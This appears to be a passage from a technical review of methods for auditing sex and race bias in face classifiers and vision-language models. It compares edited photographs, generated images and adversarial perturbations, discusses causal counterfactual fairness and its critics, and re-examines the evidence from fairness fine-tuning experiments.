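Newer image editors follow written instructions closely enough to edit one face in a real photograph. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations for *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two sexes. They instructed the model to keep the clothing, pose, expression, approximate age and lighting, but allowed it to change the hairstyle where necessary to fit the new face.

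They measured leakage more carefully than the earlier audits did. The average pixel changed by 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, a sixfold difference. But the face is a small part of most photographs, and if it fills less than about 13% of the picture, the total change is larger outside the face than inside.

A vision-language model then labelled each expression as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of the pictures, the label differed from the most common one for that photograph. Excluding those pictures hardly changed the results on which face looks safer to approach. But with only three labels, a smile that becomes broader is still labelled as smiling, so the audit would miss the kind of leakage that Shukla and colleagues saw in StyleGAN2.

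Changing only the face can also create a mismatch, such as a woman's face with a body and clothes that look like a man's. The gap between men and women in the models' salary and education guesses was about a third larger when the edited sex differed from the sex in the source photograph than when the two matched.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and DeepSeek-VL2. Newer models have since overtaken all five. In the first of three tests, a model saw two versions of one photograph and had to choose the person who probably earned more. The four models with reported results favoured men and usually white people. In 79% of the pairings between two groups, Gemini chose the same group more than 90% of the time. When asked which person they would feel comfortable asking for directions, the models favoured women, though much less consistently.

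These effects are large, but the model was prompted to judge as people in society might, even if the judgment reflected a stereotype. The forced choice also exaggerates small preferences, because a model that slightly prefers one group can pick it every time.

In the second test, the model saw one picture and chose a salary bracket or a level of education. Every model with usable answers chose higher salary brackets for men on average, but the uncertainty was large. Across eight combinations of model and question, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero once for the gap between the sexes and four times for race. Chen and colleagues put more weight on a measure of how far each group's distribution of answers differs from the overall one, and its interval excluded zero in all eight. That measure can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero, just as noise raises a mean absolute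 change.

They also flipped the pictures left to right, which is close to a control perturbation. This changed 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers, but it didn't significantly change the differences between groups. The share of answers that change when faces are edited would have to be well above those figures to show anything about race or sex.

The third test is the most like a real decision. The model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary after receiving an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. Chen and colleagues combined every biography with every portrait for the same occupation, which gave 24,000 cases. When all occupations were pooled, the applicant's sex had no statistically significant effect for Llama, GPT-5 or Gemini, and race had a significant effect only for Llama. Pooling can cancel out effects that run in opposite directions, so the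 results for individual occupations matter too. For GPT-5, one of the 18 tests on individual occupations was significant at the usual 5% threshold, which is about what chance would produce. For Gemini, six were, including an effect of sex on salaries for cooks and lawyers.

To check how much the results depend on the editor, Chen and colleagues remade 120 of the pictures with OpenAI's image model and repeated the second test. For each combination of model and question, they compared the direction of the race and sex gaps under the two editors. The directions agreed in 50% to 100% of cases, and in five of the twelve comparisons agreement was 50%, no better than chance. They conclude that the broad pattern holds under both editors, but the agreement is too weak to support that conclusion for the direction of a particular gap. They didn't repeat the forced-choice test, where the effects were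 largest, with the second editor.

### Reading other attributes from a perturbed image

Perturbed pairs need the same scrutiny, since an attack on sex may also change the network's features for age, make-up or expression. When Rozsa and colleagues flipped "wearing lipstick" and "heavy makeup" flipped with it, they had defined the attack's goal so as to leave the other attributes alone. For attribute $i$ and original image $x_0$, the attack lowers

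$$f_i(x)^2 + \sum_{k \neq i} \big(f_k(x) - f_k(x_0)\big)^2$$

The sum is meant to keep the scores for all other attributes at their starting values. But each term and its gradient are zero at the start, so the sum has no effect on the first step, and therefore none on a one-step attack.

A tester can measure the leakage by reading other attributes from the same backbone:

1. Fit an extra output layer for each attribute of interest, such as age, make-up or glasses, using unaltered photographs.
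2. Run the original and the perturbed copy through these layers and record how much each logit changes.
3. Divide the average change by the difference between real photographs with and without the attribute.
4. Repeat the measurement for an attack on an unrelated attribute, as a control.

For attribute $k$, the third step gives

$$\text{leakage}_k = \frac{\overline{z_k(x') - z_k(x)}}{\bar z_k^{\,\text{with}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{without}}}$$

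Suppose the make-up logit averages +3 for faces with make-up and −3 for faces without, and the attack from "woman" to "man" lowers it by 4. The leakage is then −4/6, or about −0.67. In the network's features, the perturbed copy has moved two thirds of the way from a made-up face to a bare one, though the lipstick in the picture looks the same.

The extra layers have to be attached to the tested model's own backbone. A separate network or a human viewer is better for assessing a visible edit, but a faint perturbation often has little effect on other networks. A second network's output might show no change in make-up even though the tested network's make-up features had changed a lot.

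If make-up has leaked, a second attack can help estimate how much it matters. In an invented example, the attack on sex raises the sex logit by 8, lowers the make-up logit by 4 and lowers the smile logit by 0.8. An attack on make-up raises the sex logit by 2, lowers the make-up logit by 6 and lowers the smile logit by 0.7. If the smile logit responds to both in proportion, with strengths $\alpha$ for sex and $\beta$ for make-up, then

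$$8\alpha - 4\beta = -0.8, \qquad 2\alpha - 6\beta = -0.7$$

The solution is $\alpha = -0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so half of the 0.8 comes through the sex reading and half through make-up. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed, which can be partly checked using the other layers.

A tester could also design the attack to prevent the leakage. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) describes privacy perturbations that suppress some attributes while preserving others. The tester could preserve age and glasses, but not smiling, since preserving smiling would hide the dependence the test is meant to detect. Even then, an unchanged output for age means only that the changes in the features cancel out in that one layer.

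Expression is the hardest case because the layer that predicts the smile from the backbone's features is the smile classifier. A change in its output could therefore reflect either dependence or leakage. With an edited photograph, a person can look at the mouth to check whether the edit changed the expression.

### What each kind of pair is good for

The main practical differences are these:

| | Perturbed pair | Fully generated set | Edited real photograph |
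|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the tested model | Weights, and labelled photographs for an attribute layer | Outputs only | Outputs only |
| What a viewer sees | The same picture twice | Different people in similar scenes | A different face in the same scene |
| Likely leakage | Any feature that the backbone mixes with sex | Clothing, background, stereotyped looks | Make-up, age, expression, a face that doesn't suit the body |
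| Realism | Looks like the original, but may have features unlike those of any real photograph | Furthest from real photographs in the comparison by Sirotkin and colleagues | Real scene, possible artefacts on the face |
| Use on another model | Usually needs a new attack | Same pictures work | Same pictures work |

Attacks filtered through a diffusion model fall in between, because people can see the change but the tester still needs the weights.

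Edited pairs can be reused across models. Chen and colleagues showed the same 480 pictures to five models, so differences in the answers reflect differences between the models. With perturbations, each model gets its own set of images, and one model may look less dependent on sex only because it was harder to attack. But an edited pair can test only the features that the editor changed. *Gender Slopes* edited only facial skin, so its pairs can't show whether a service also responds to a woman's hair or clothes.

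Edited photographs are better for an outside audit of a deployed system. They are usually the only choice, because the auditor doesn't have the weights. They also test something people can recognise, such as how the system responds to a more masculine face. Perturbed pairs are more useful to a developer who has the weights and wants to know whether the network's features for sex and for smiling overlap.

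### Running both on one model

On one smile classifier, Shukla and colleagues compared fine-tuning on their perturbed faces with an earlier method that trains on GAN-made counterfactuals. This compares the two kinds of pair as training data for correcting a classifier, but it doesn't test whether they would give the same estimate of how much the classifier depended on sex before correction.

To compare the two methods, a researcher could train smile classifiers on sets of photographs in which the correlation between sex and smiling rises from zero to very strong. The classifiers' reliance on signs of sex should rise with it. The researcher would then take, say, 1,000 test photographs and make one edited copy of each for all the classifiers to share, plus a separate perturbed copy of each for every classifier. A good test should rank the classifiers roughly by the strength of the correlation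 in their training photographs, and its result for the classifier trained with no correlation should be close to its control.

The two tests could easily give different results. In the earlier example with grain and jaw, the attack mainly affected the smile classifier that uses the grain, while an edit to the jaw alone would affect only the classifier that uses the jaw. If only the edited pairs change the smile prediction, the classifier probably uses a visible sign of sex that the attack barely changed, or the edit changed the smile. Looking at the mouths would help distinguish these explanations. If only the perturbed pairs change the prediction, the classifier may use a cue that the editor left alone, or the attack may have also changed the smile features. Reading the other attributes from the backbone would help distinguish these.

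## Which features should change when sex or race changes

When perturbed and edited pairs give different results for a classifier, the tester has to decide whether the perturbed or the edited copy was the right one to compare with the original. Shukla describes counterfactual reasoning as "holding all factors constant while changing desired attributes". That is easy when the tester changes a name on a job application, but with a portrait the tester first has to decide whether beard, hair and make-up are part of the person's sex or factors to hold constant.

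### The smallest edit and the causal definition

An adversarial attack changes whatever flips the attribute classifier most cheaply. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues defined it, requires something else. Their definition relies on a causal model, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect. The equations also contain background terms, $U$, for everything about the person that the graph leaves out. For a person with features $x$ and protected attribute $a$, let

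$$p_v(y) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow v}(U)=y \mid x, a\big)$$

be the probability that the prediction $\hat{Y}$ would be $y$ if someone set the attribute to $v$ and let the equations run. The prediction is fair to this person if $p_{a'}(y) = p_a(y)$ for every answer $y$ and every other value $a'$. Working out $p_{a'}(y)$ takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background terms from what is known about the person.
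2. Action: set the attribute to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything the attribute causes, with the same background terms.

When sex changes between the two images, every feature it causes must change too, even if the attribute classifier would have flipped without those changes. All other features must stay the same, including any that would have made the classifier easier to flip.

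For an invented example, take two visible features, beard $b$ and hair length $h$, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $s$ be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and suppose that sex affects both features:

$$b = s\,u_b, \qquad h = 0.7 - 0.4s + u_h$$

The background term $u_b$ is 1 for people who would have a beard as men and 0 for everyone else. The term $u_h$ is how much longer a person's hair is than the average for their sex. A woman with a hair length of 0.8 has $u_h = 0.1$, so her hair length as a man would be 0.4. Her photograph doesn't show whether she would have a beard as a man, because $b$ is 0 for every woman. If 40% of men have beards, the causal definition therefore requires two possible copies, one with a beard, weighted 40%, and one without, weighted 60%.

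Jung and colleagues treat hair length as correlated with sex but not caused by it. If we likewise remove the arrow from sex to hair length, the copy keeps her hair at 0.8. The table compares these copies with the smallest edit, in $L_2$ norm, that brings an attribute classifier with the logit $2b - 4h + 2$ to its threshold. The last column shows the effect on a blond-hair classifier whose logit includes the term $3h$.

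| Image | Beard | Hair length | Sex logit | Change in blond logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0 | 0.80 | −1.2 | |
| Smallest edit | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Sex affects beard and hair | 0 or 1 | 0.40 | +0.4 or +2.4 | −1.20 |
| Sex affects beard only | 0 or 1 | 0.80 | −1.2 or +0.8 | 0 |

The same blond-hair classifier is unfair to this woman under one graph and fair under the other. The attack produces a number between the two results that is correct under neither graph. In the last row, one correct copy is a clean-shaven man with long hair, but the attribute classifier still classifies him as a woman. Whether the prediction flips therefore doesn't establish whether a copy is correct.

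Which graph is right depends on what "sex" means. Having grown up as a girl or a boy affects hair length through convention, so under that meaning the graph should have an arrow from sex to hair length. The arrow doesn't belong if "sex" means the bodily traits visible in the picture, since traits like jaw shape don't affect hair length. Data can't settle which meaning to use, and Jung and colleagues chose the bodily one when they drew up their annotators' list of features, with help from GPT-4o and fairness experts.

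### A causal graph inside an image generator

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma build the three steps into an image generator called ImageCFGen. The user draws the graph that connects the labelled attributes, and the program estimates the equations from data. An encoder $E$ turns the photograph $x$ and its attributes $a$ into a code for everything else in the picture. The user changes an attribute, the equations update any others it affects, and the generator $G$ draws a new face from the old code and the updated attributes $a_c$:

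$$x_c = G\big(E(x,a),\, a_c\big)$$

They used these faces to test a classifier that labels CelebA portraits as attractive or not. Because the generator doesn't reproduce a photograph exactly, they compared each edited face with the generator's unedited version. Their bias score is the share of faces whose label changed from "not attractive" to "attractive", minus the share whose label changed the other way. They treated scores above 0.05 or below -0.05 as significant.

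| Change to the face | Answers changed | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 7.3% | −0.009 |
| Brightened | 19.2% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | +0.018 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | −0.020 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | +0.041 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | +0.158 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | +0.073 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | +0.164 |

Adding pale skin made the classifier more likely to call a face attractive for all three hair colours. Dash and colleagues describe the opposite effect for blond hair in their text, but the bias score matches the figures in their table. They also report a bias on hair colour, but no single colour reached their threshold.

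Brightening the picture works as a control. It changed the answers for 19% of the faces, more than any of the edits did, but the changes went about equally in both directions, so the score was almost zero. This reveals a gap in the proof that a classifier with a score of zero is counterfactually fair.

The causal graph had little effect in this experiment because it has no arrows between skin and hair colour. It mattered more in a second experiment, on age, where Dash and colleagues drew arrows from youth to grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline. Making young people look old gave a score of −0.136, and making old people look young gave +0.087. Some of that may come from the glasses, which a tester whose graph had no arrow from youth to glasses would have left unchanged. Dash and colleagues don't report the scores without those arrows, so we don't know how much the graph contributed.

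They drew no causal graph for CelebA's "Male" label, arguing that inconsistent social perceptions of gender would make it hard to draw one free of bias. They call an earlier graph, with arrows from gender to smiling and narrow eyes, problematic. For a smile classifier, the result would depend on whether the graph included the arrow to smiling. If being a man made people smile less, the correct male copy of a smiling woman would have a weaker smile, and a classifier that looked only at mouths would be counterfactually unfair. Without the arrow, the weaker smile would count as leakage.

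### Whether photographs can determine the second image

Even when everyone agrees on the causal graph, the data may be consistent with several different counterfactual copies. A counterfactual is identifiable if all causal models that produce the same observed data give the same answer. The counterfactual in the hair-length example is not identifiable without further assumptions. Suppose $u_h$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, and replace the equation for men, $h = 0.3 + u_h$, with $h = 0.3 - u_h$. Men's hair lengths have the same distribution as before, so no collection of photographs could distinguish the two equations. But the male copy of the woman with a hair length of 0.8 now has a hair length of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

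For a single number such as hair length, researchers can exclude the second equation by assuming that the change preserves people's order, so that the longest-haired women become the longest-haired men. An image has thousands of values and no obvious order. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, replace order with a condition on the equation $f$ that turns background terms $u$ into an image:

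$$\big\langle f(a,u_1) - f(a,u_2),\; u_1 - u_2 \big\rangle \ge 0$$

The equation that generates images must never turn a difference between two people's background terms into a difference in the opposite direction between their images. Many equations could meet this condition. Optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, selects one of them. The resulting copy is right only if real images arise in the way that equation describes.

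De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues first tested their method on points on ellipses, where they knew the correct answers. Its average error was 0.76%, while an earlier method had an error of 607% on the same kind of problem. They then changed sex, race, age and disease in chest X-rays. When they changed race, a race classifier's score on the edited X-rays differed by 0.05 points from its score on real ones, compared with 8.64 points for an earlier generator. They warn that such checks don't show that the counterfactuals are identified.

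Portraits are likely to break two conditions of the main theorem. The first is that the background terms are independent of the attribute. If hair length correlates with sex but isn't caused by it, and the graph has no separate entry for hair length, then hair length is a background term that depends on sex. A generator that knows only each person's sex would then tend to shorten the hair when changing a woman to a man, as if sex had caused its length. The second condition is that the image reveals the background terms, but a woman's portrait doesn't show what beard she would have had as a man.

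Other recent work is similarly cautious. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adds causal knowledge to a text-to-image model, leaves exact identifiability as an open problem. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes the known conditions for exact identifiability as demanding in practice.

### The objection that sex and race are not switches

Some critics reject the question of what a person would look like with a different race or sex. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that counterfactual causal models are the wrong way to detect discrimination, in law and in social science. A 2019 Phenomenal World essay describes race in such models as "toggled white or black atop a causal diagram".

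In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to modularity, the assumption that one arrow in a causal graph can change while everything else keeps its effects and its meaning. They compare sex with being Catholic. A graph might have arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in the resurrection. Under modularity, all Catholics could attend Saturday services at a temple instead, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now. But Mass and the belief are part of what makes someone Catholic, not effects of being Catholic. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that, in the same way, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is part of what sex means in society.

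Their main argument for this view compares sex with earlobe shape. An admissions officer who rejects people for having attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong, because society already treats men and women differently in many other ways. If sex were only a bodily trait, like earlobe shape, nobody would have a special reason to test whether a model depends on it.

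Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion about race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If history and power created them, changing one person's race while holding the rest of their life fixed makes little sense. That leaves the view of race as a biological trait, which they consider scientifically outdated. Kusner and colleagues had suggested getting around this by experimenting on how people perceive someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race to experiment on.

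A test of visible cues can avoid most of these difficulties. A tester can edit a photograph's pixels to change the jaw but not the hair, then record what the model does. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can easily imagine a similar test for an individual applicant, in which a decision-maker is told that the applicant is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and the decision is then observed. They deny only that this would isolate an effect of being Catholic. The problem of perception is also smaller if the tester names the cue and says who judged it.

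This reply works, but it limits the conclusion. The test shows that the model responds to a type of jaw, and calling that sex discrimination requires a separate argument about what such jaws mean in society. The objection also affects which edits the tester should make. If hair and make-up are part of what it means to be seen as a woman, the tester should edit them as well as the face, both separately and together.

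### What an annotator's label makes the attack change

This reply applies less well to perturbed pairs than to edited ones, because the tester doesn't choose the cues. The attack uses whatever cues the attribute layer learned from CelebA's "Male" label, which may include hair and make-up.

The annotators' habits can therefore affect what the attack changes. Suppose that 100 portraits show long-haired people with ambiguous faces, and that half of them are women. If the annotators label 80 of them as women because of their hair, the layer learns to associate long hair with "woman", although it doesn't indicate sex in this group. The attack will then tend to weaken the features for long hair. A tester who calls the result "the same person as a man" is treating the annotators' guess as a fact about sex.

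Binary labels also can't represent anything between their two values. The attribute layer may give an androgynous face and a blurred one similar intermediate scores. Jung and colleagues warn that a binary label can't fully represent even the physical traits they limited themselves to.

The results of Dash and colleagues need the same care. "Pale skin" describes skin tone, so their finding concerns skin tone and not race as a whole. Whether a face is "attractive" is a matter of opinion, and the classifier may be reproducing the taste of whoever labelled the photographs.

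A tester could make the attack more specific by having several people label jaw shape, facial hair, hair length and make-up separately, then fitting one layer to each set of labels and attacking the layers one at a time. This would at least tie each result to a named cue, although people might still be unable to see the change.

With a single "Male" layer, a finding could read like this (the numbers are invented):

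A perturbation of at most 2.55 levels changed this network's prediction to male for 900 of 1,000 portraits that CelebA labels as not male. The smile logit fell by an average of 0.8 in those 900 portraits. Perturbations of the same size aimed at shuffled labels lowered it by 0.1.

This wording doesn't depend on a causal graph, so people who disagree about whether to draw an arrow from sex to hair length can all accept it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann should also accept it, since it attributes nothing to sex on its own. Someone who uses the causal definition would have to defend a graph and its equations to add that the classifier scores these people lower because they are women. For the same claim, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask for an account of what being a woman means in the society that produced the photographs.

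## Whether training on the pairs confirms the diagnosis

If a perturbation changes the smile prediction because the classifier uses signs of sex, training the classifier to ignore the perturbation should make it use those signs less. The gap between men and women should also shrink on unperturbed photographs. Researchers have used three main methods to train models on perturbed pairs, mostly to make the models fairer, but their results also serve as a check on the test.

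Training on the pairs can wrongly seem to confirm or refute the diagnosis. Extra training can narrow the gap for reasons unrelated to sex, such as a general rise in accuracy. A gap can also persist after a model has learned to ignore the difference within pairs, as it did when Jung and colleagues trained a blond-hair classifier to give the same answer for a photograph and its edited copy.

### Why the perturbations need renewing

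Zhang and Sang use perturbed faces to make up for missing groups in the training data, such as men with arched eyebrows. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train a sex layer on the backbone's current features.
2. Attack that layer, so that it assigns photographs of the overrepresented sex to the other one.
3. Train the backbone and the target layer on the original and perturbed photographs together.

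Across 34 CelebA tasks, the accuracy gaps between men and women after ordinary training added up to 5.48, an average of 16.1 percentage points per task. The full method reduced the sum to 3.27, or 9.6 points per task. Balanced accuracy, which gives small groups the same weight as large ones, rose from 73.57% to 74.30%. Discarding photographs until the groups were equal in size reduced the sum further, to 2.35, but balanced accuracy fell to 66.35%.

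Balancing the data therefore narrows the gap without any attack. The perturbed faces are evidence for the diagnosis only if training on them has some of the same effect as training on real photographs of the other sex. Faces made once, by attacking a separate sex classifier, had almost none of that effect.

Zhang and Sang attribute this to a loss of transfer between tasks. The eyebrow label stays the same, so training pushes the network to cancel any shift that the perturbation causes in the features it uses to predict that label. The perturbed face then adds little more to the training set than a second copy of the woman's original image would.

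Suppose an eyebrow classifier uses both the picture's grain and the person's jaw as signs of sex, and a fixed set of perturbations changes only the grain. The network can learn to ignore the grain and keep using the jaw, so most of the gap remains. If the sex layer then trains on the new features, it has to rely on the jaw, and a new attack will change the jaw features. Renewing the perturbations prevents the network from simply switching to another sign of sex.

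The faces made only once are also the closest these experiments come to a control. Adding them put extra, slightly noisy images into the same underrepresented groups but barely changed the gap, so extra images alone don't explain why the full method worked. Random noise renewed in every round would have been a better control, but Zhang and Sang did not try it. The full method also makes the sex layer robust to attack, so its perturbations may be visible. Its result is therefore stronger evidence about perturbed faces in general than about the faint perturbations in ASACs.

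### Scoring a model with the attack it trained on

FairVLP, the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose for vision-language models, alters each picture and caption in the same way as their CounterBias test. It then hides some of the caption's words and trains the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid V, L)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid V', L')\big)$$

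Here $V$ and $L$ are the original picture and caption, and $V'$ and $L'$ are the altered ones. The first term rewards the model for predicting the hidden words correctly in both versions. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two sets of predicted probabilities differ more. The attack runs again at every training step.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with ALBEF's architecture on COCO and scored them with CounterBias. The scores are in percent, and lower means less measured bias.

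| Training method | Activities: combined | Image-only | Text-only | Occupations: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.02 | 11.10 | 4.89 | 14.84 |
| More dropout | 11.17 | 9.54 | 4.39 | 13.52 |
| Faces edited with CycleGAN | 10.92 | 9.23 | 4.32 | 12.07 |
| FairVLP, altered captions only | 8.53 | 7.46 | 3.82 | 11.23 |
| FairVLP, altered pictures only | 8.41 | 7.23 | 3.91 | 9.11 |
| FairVLP | 6.97 | 6.76 | 3.29 | 7.74 |

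CounterBias measures how much the model's predictions change when an attack alters the predicted sex, and FairVLP trains the model to keep that change small. The fall from 13.02 to 6.97 therefore shows that the training achieved its own goal on the test pictures, but it is not independent evidence for the diagnosis. Some of those pictures may also have been in the training data, since the training data and the test set, VL-Bias, both take pictures from COCO.

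General regularisation explains part of FairVLP's reduction in the combined activity score. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, without any reference to sex. Increasing dropout lowered the score by 1.85 points, nearly a third of FairVLP's reduction.

The comparison with CycleGAN, an image-editing network, doesn't show that perturbed pictures make better training pairs than edited ones. The model trained on CycleGAN's edits lacked the loss term that penalises different predictions within a pair, so the two methods differ in more than their pictures. Scoring both models with an adversarial attack also favours the one trained on such attacks. A fairer comparison would have used the edited faces with the full FairVLP loss and scored both models on ordinary pictures.

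The variant that trained only on altered captions gives better evidence. Its image-only score for activities fell from 11.10 to 7.46, almost as far as the score of the variant trained on perturbed pictures. Learning to resist pixel noise can't explain this drop, because the caption-only variant trained on no perturbed pictures. The most likely explanation is that both scores respond to associations between sex and activity that the model uses for pictures and text. However, the penalty for different predictions might also make a model less responsive to changes of any kind, and a control word such as "grass" would have tested this.

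Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the models match pictures with captions after further training. On the Flickr30K collection, the ordinary model and the FairVLP model both ranked the right caption first for 90.8% of pictures. The ordinary model ranked the right picture first for 79.4% of captions, and FairVLP did so for 78.9%. FairVLP therefore did little harm to the model's main task, but these figures don't measure bias. Counting the men and women in the pictures retrieved for "a person shopping" would have given an independent check of bias with the same models.

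### Fine-tuning on ASACs

Shukla and colleagues take a classifier trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and fine-tune it for 10 more. For every photograph in a batch, they keep the original and make perturbed copies with budgets of 0.001 and 0.01. Each image's difficulty score is 1 minus the probability that the smile classifier gives to the correct answer. In the version in Shukla's thesis, the training program sorts the images from easy to difficult, splits them into three smaller batches and updates the network after each.

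The results come from ordinary test photographs, unlike FairVLP's scores. The table shows the difference in equalized odds (DEO) and the accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The protected attribute is sex in every row except the last, where the classifier predicts sex and the protected attribute is age. The last column shows what the DEO would have been if every group's error rates had fallen in proportion to the overall error rate.

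| Target | DEO before | DEO after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | DEO if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.088 | 0.050 | 84.29% | 91.91% | 0.045 |
| Big nose | 0.332 | 0.354 | 80.77% | 82.05% | 0.310 |
| Wavy hair | 0.347 | 0.340 | 81.15% | 82.01% | 0.331 |
| Young | 0.103 | 0.101 | 82.47% | 85.12% | 0.087 |
| Pointy nose | 0.289 | 0.282 | 69.85% | 72.97% | 0.259 |
| Attractive | 0.285 | 0.281 | 74.65% | 73.10% | 0.302 |
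| Arched eyebrows | 0.482 | 0.438 | 75.90% | 77.84% | 0.443 |
| Sex (UTKFace) | 0.216 | 0.195 | 65.81% | 71.08% | 0.183 |

DEO consists of differences in error rates, so a classifier that makes half as many mistakes for both men and women will have half the DEO, even if it still makes relatively more mistakes for one sex. The smile classifier's error rate fell by 49% and its DEO by 43%, so its higher accuracy is enough to explain the smaller gap. In six of the eight rows, the DEO after fine-tuning is higher than the proportional figure in the last column.

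"Attractive" is the most interesting exception, because its accuracy fell. The gap in the share of "attractive" faces the classifier recognised shrank from 0.268 to 0.221. But the DEO hardly changed, so the gap in false alarms must have grown, whichever definition of DEO Shukla used. For "young", both DEO values are slightly too low for the reported gap in equal opportunity, so they may contain an error.

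Big noses and wavy hair had much larger gaps than smiles, and so more room for improvement. Yet fine-tuning with projected gradient descent instead of the fast gradient sign method raised DEO to 0.374 for big noses and 0.383 for wavy hair. On UTKFace, a collection of everyday face photographs, the gap in equal opportunity between age groups fell only from 0.180 to 0.175, and the gap in demographic parity grew from 0.155 to 0.184. These results are at best weak support for applying the method to age.

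### A weak classifier to begin with

Sex and smiling are correlated in both the training and test photographs of CelebA, so signs of sex help a classifier slightly on both. A classifier that stopped using them should lose a little accuracy, but the smile classifier gained almost 8 points, which must have come from something else.

The starting classifiers were probably poor. Shukla and colleagues tested smile classifiers on CelebA with four backbones of different sizes. Their accuracies were between 80.36% and 86.60% before fine-tuning and between 90.78% and 91.91% after. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, accuracy for wavy hair rose from 63.29% to 88.29%. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on the same photographs shouldn't add 25 points to a classifier that was already well trained.

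After 50 epochs, the problem may have been overfitting, where a network memorises its training photographs and does worse on new ones. In that case, almost any variation in the training images could help. The number of updates also matters, because with three batches for every original one, 10 epochs of fine-tuning involve as many updates as 30 ordinary epochs.

Another result in the same comparison supports this explanation. When Shukla and colleagues ran Zhang and Sang's method on the smile task, accuracy rose to 91.74%, almost as high as with ASACs, but the DEO fell only to 0.077. For big noses and wavy hair, that method raised accuracy slightly but widened the gaps. The jump in smile accuracy therefore doesn't depend on how the classifier is trained with ASACs. Training with GAN-made counterfactuals raised smile accuracy only to 86.50%, so not every kind of extra data helped equally.

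The experiments with different budgets also suggest that the perturbation itself may matter little. Training on copies with a budget of 0.001 alone gave a DEO of 0.054 and an accuracy of 91.62%, while a budget 50 times larger gave 0.055 and 91.71%. If the benefit came from learning to ignore the perturbation, changing its size this much should have made some difference. Combining budgets of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.05 gave a worse DEO of 0.065.

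Shukla and colleagues also compared ways of ordering the images:

| Order | DEO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055 | 91.23% |
| Easy to difficult | 0.050 | 91.79% |
| Difficult to easy | 0.058 | 92.08% |

They conclude that the order affects the balance between fairness and accuracy. But the differences may be due to chance, because what appears to be the same default setting has a DEO of 0.050 in one comparison and 0.058 in another.

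The starting gap is uncertain too. Shukla repeated the smile experiment with five random starts and reports that fine-tuning improved the results on average. Before fine-tuning, the classifiers in these runs had an average DEO of 0.14, compared with 0.088 in the main experiment, although their accuracy was nearly the same. This difference of 0.052 is larger than the reduction from fine-tuning in the main experiment. A different definition of DEO can't fully explain it, since the gap in equal opportunity was also larger, at 0.12 compared with 0.066.

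Neither the paper nor the thesis includes fine-tuning on the original photographs alone, or on copies with random noise. Either would have been quick to run, since a training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. Without these comparisons, the smaller smile gap can't count as support for the diagnosis.

### Random noise and general robustness as controls

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) did run control perturbations in *BiasAdv*. Their classifier predicts whether a face is young or old. In its training photographs, nearly all the old faces are men and nearly all the young ones are women; only 0.5% are exceptions. A classifier can therefore do well in training by relying on signs of sex, and its accuracy on the exceptions measures how far it has avoided this.

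Their method uses no labels for sex. Instead, they train a second, deliberately biased model with a loss that favours whatever is easiest to learn, which here is sex. They then perturb each photograph $x$ with age label $y$ to find

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{x}} \big[ L_{\text{biased}}(\tilde{x}, y) - \lambda\, L_{\text{main}}(\tilde{x}, y) \big]$$

The first term makes the biased model predict the wrong age. For a photograph of an old man, the easiest way to do this should be to change the features that signal a man. The second term keeps the main classifier's age prediction correct, much like the extra term in Zhang and Sang's attack. The main classifier then trains on the original and perturbed photographs, with the same age label for both.

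The controls replace these perturbations with random noise or with ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the main classifier's prediction. Lim and colleagues tested every version on ordinary photographs and averaged the results of three runs. They repeated the experiment with Learning from Failure, a method that gives more weight to training photographs the biased model gets wrong.

| Added to the training | Ordinary training: all faces | Ordinary training: exceptions | Learning from Failure: all faces | Learning from Failure: exceptions |
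|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.67% | 54.07% | 75.23% | 62.97% |
| Random noise | 77.22% | 55.00% | 80.37% | 64.27% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 75.10% | 50.68% | 79.38% | 60.80% |
| Attack on the biased model ($\lambda = 0$) | 77.80% | 56.16% | 81.07% | 66.13% |
| Full method | 78.67% | 57.73% | 81.97% | 72.40% |

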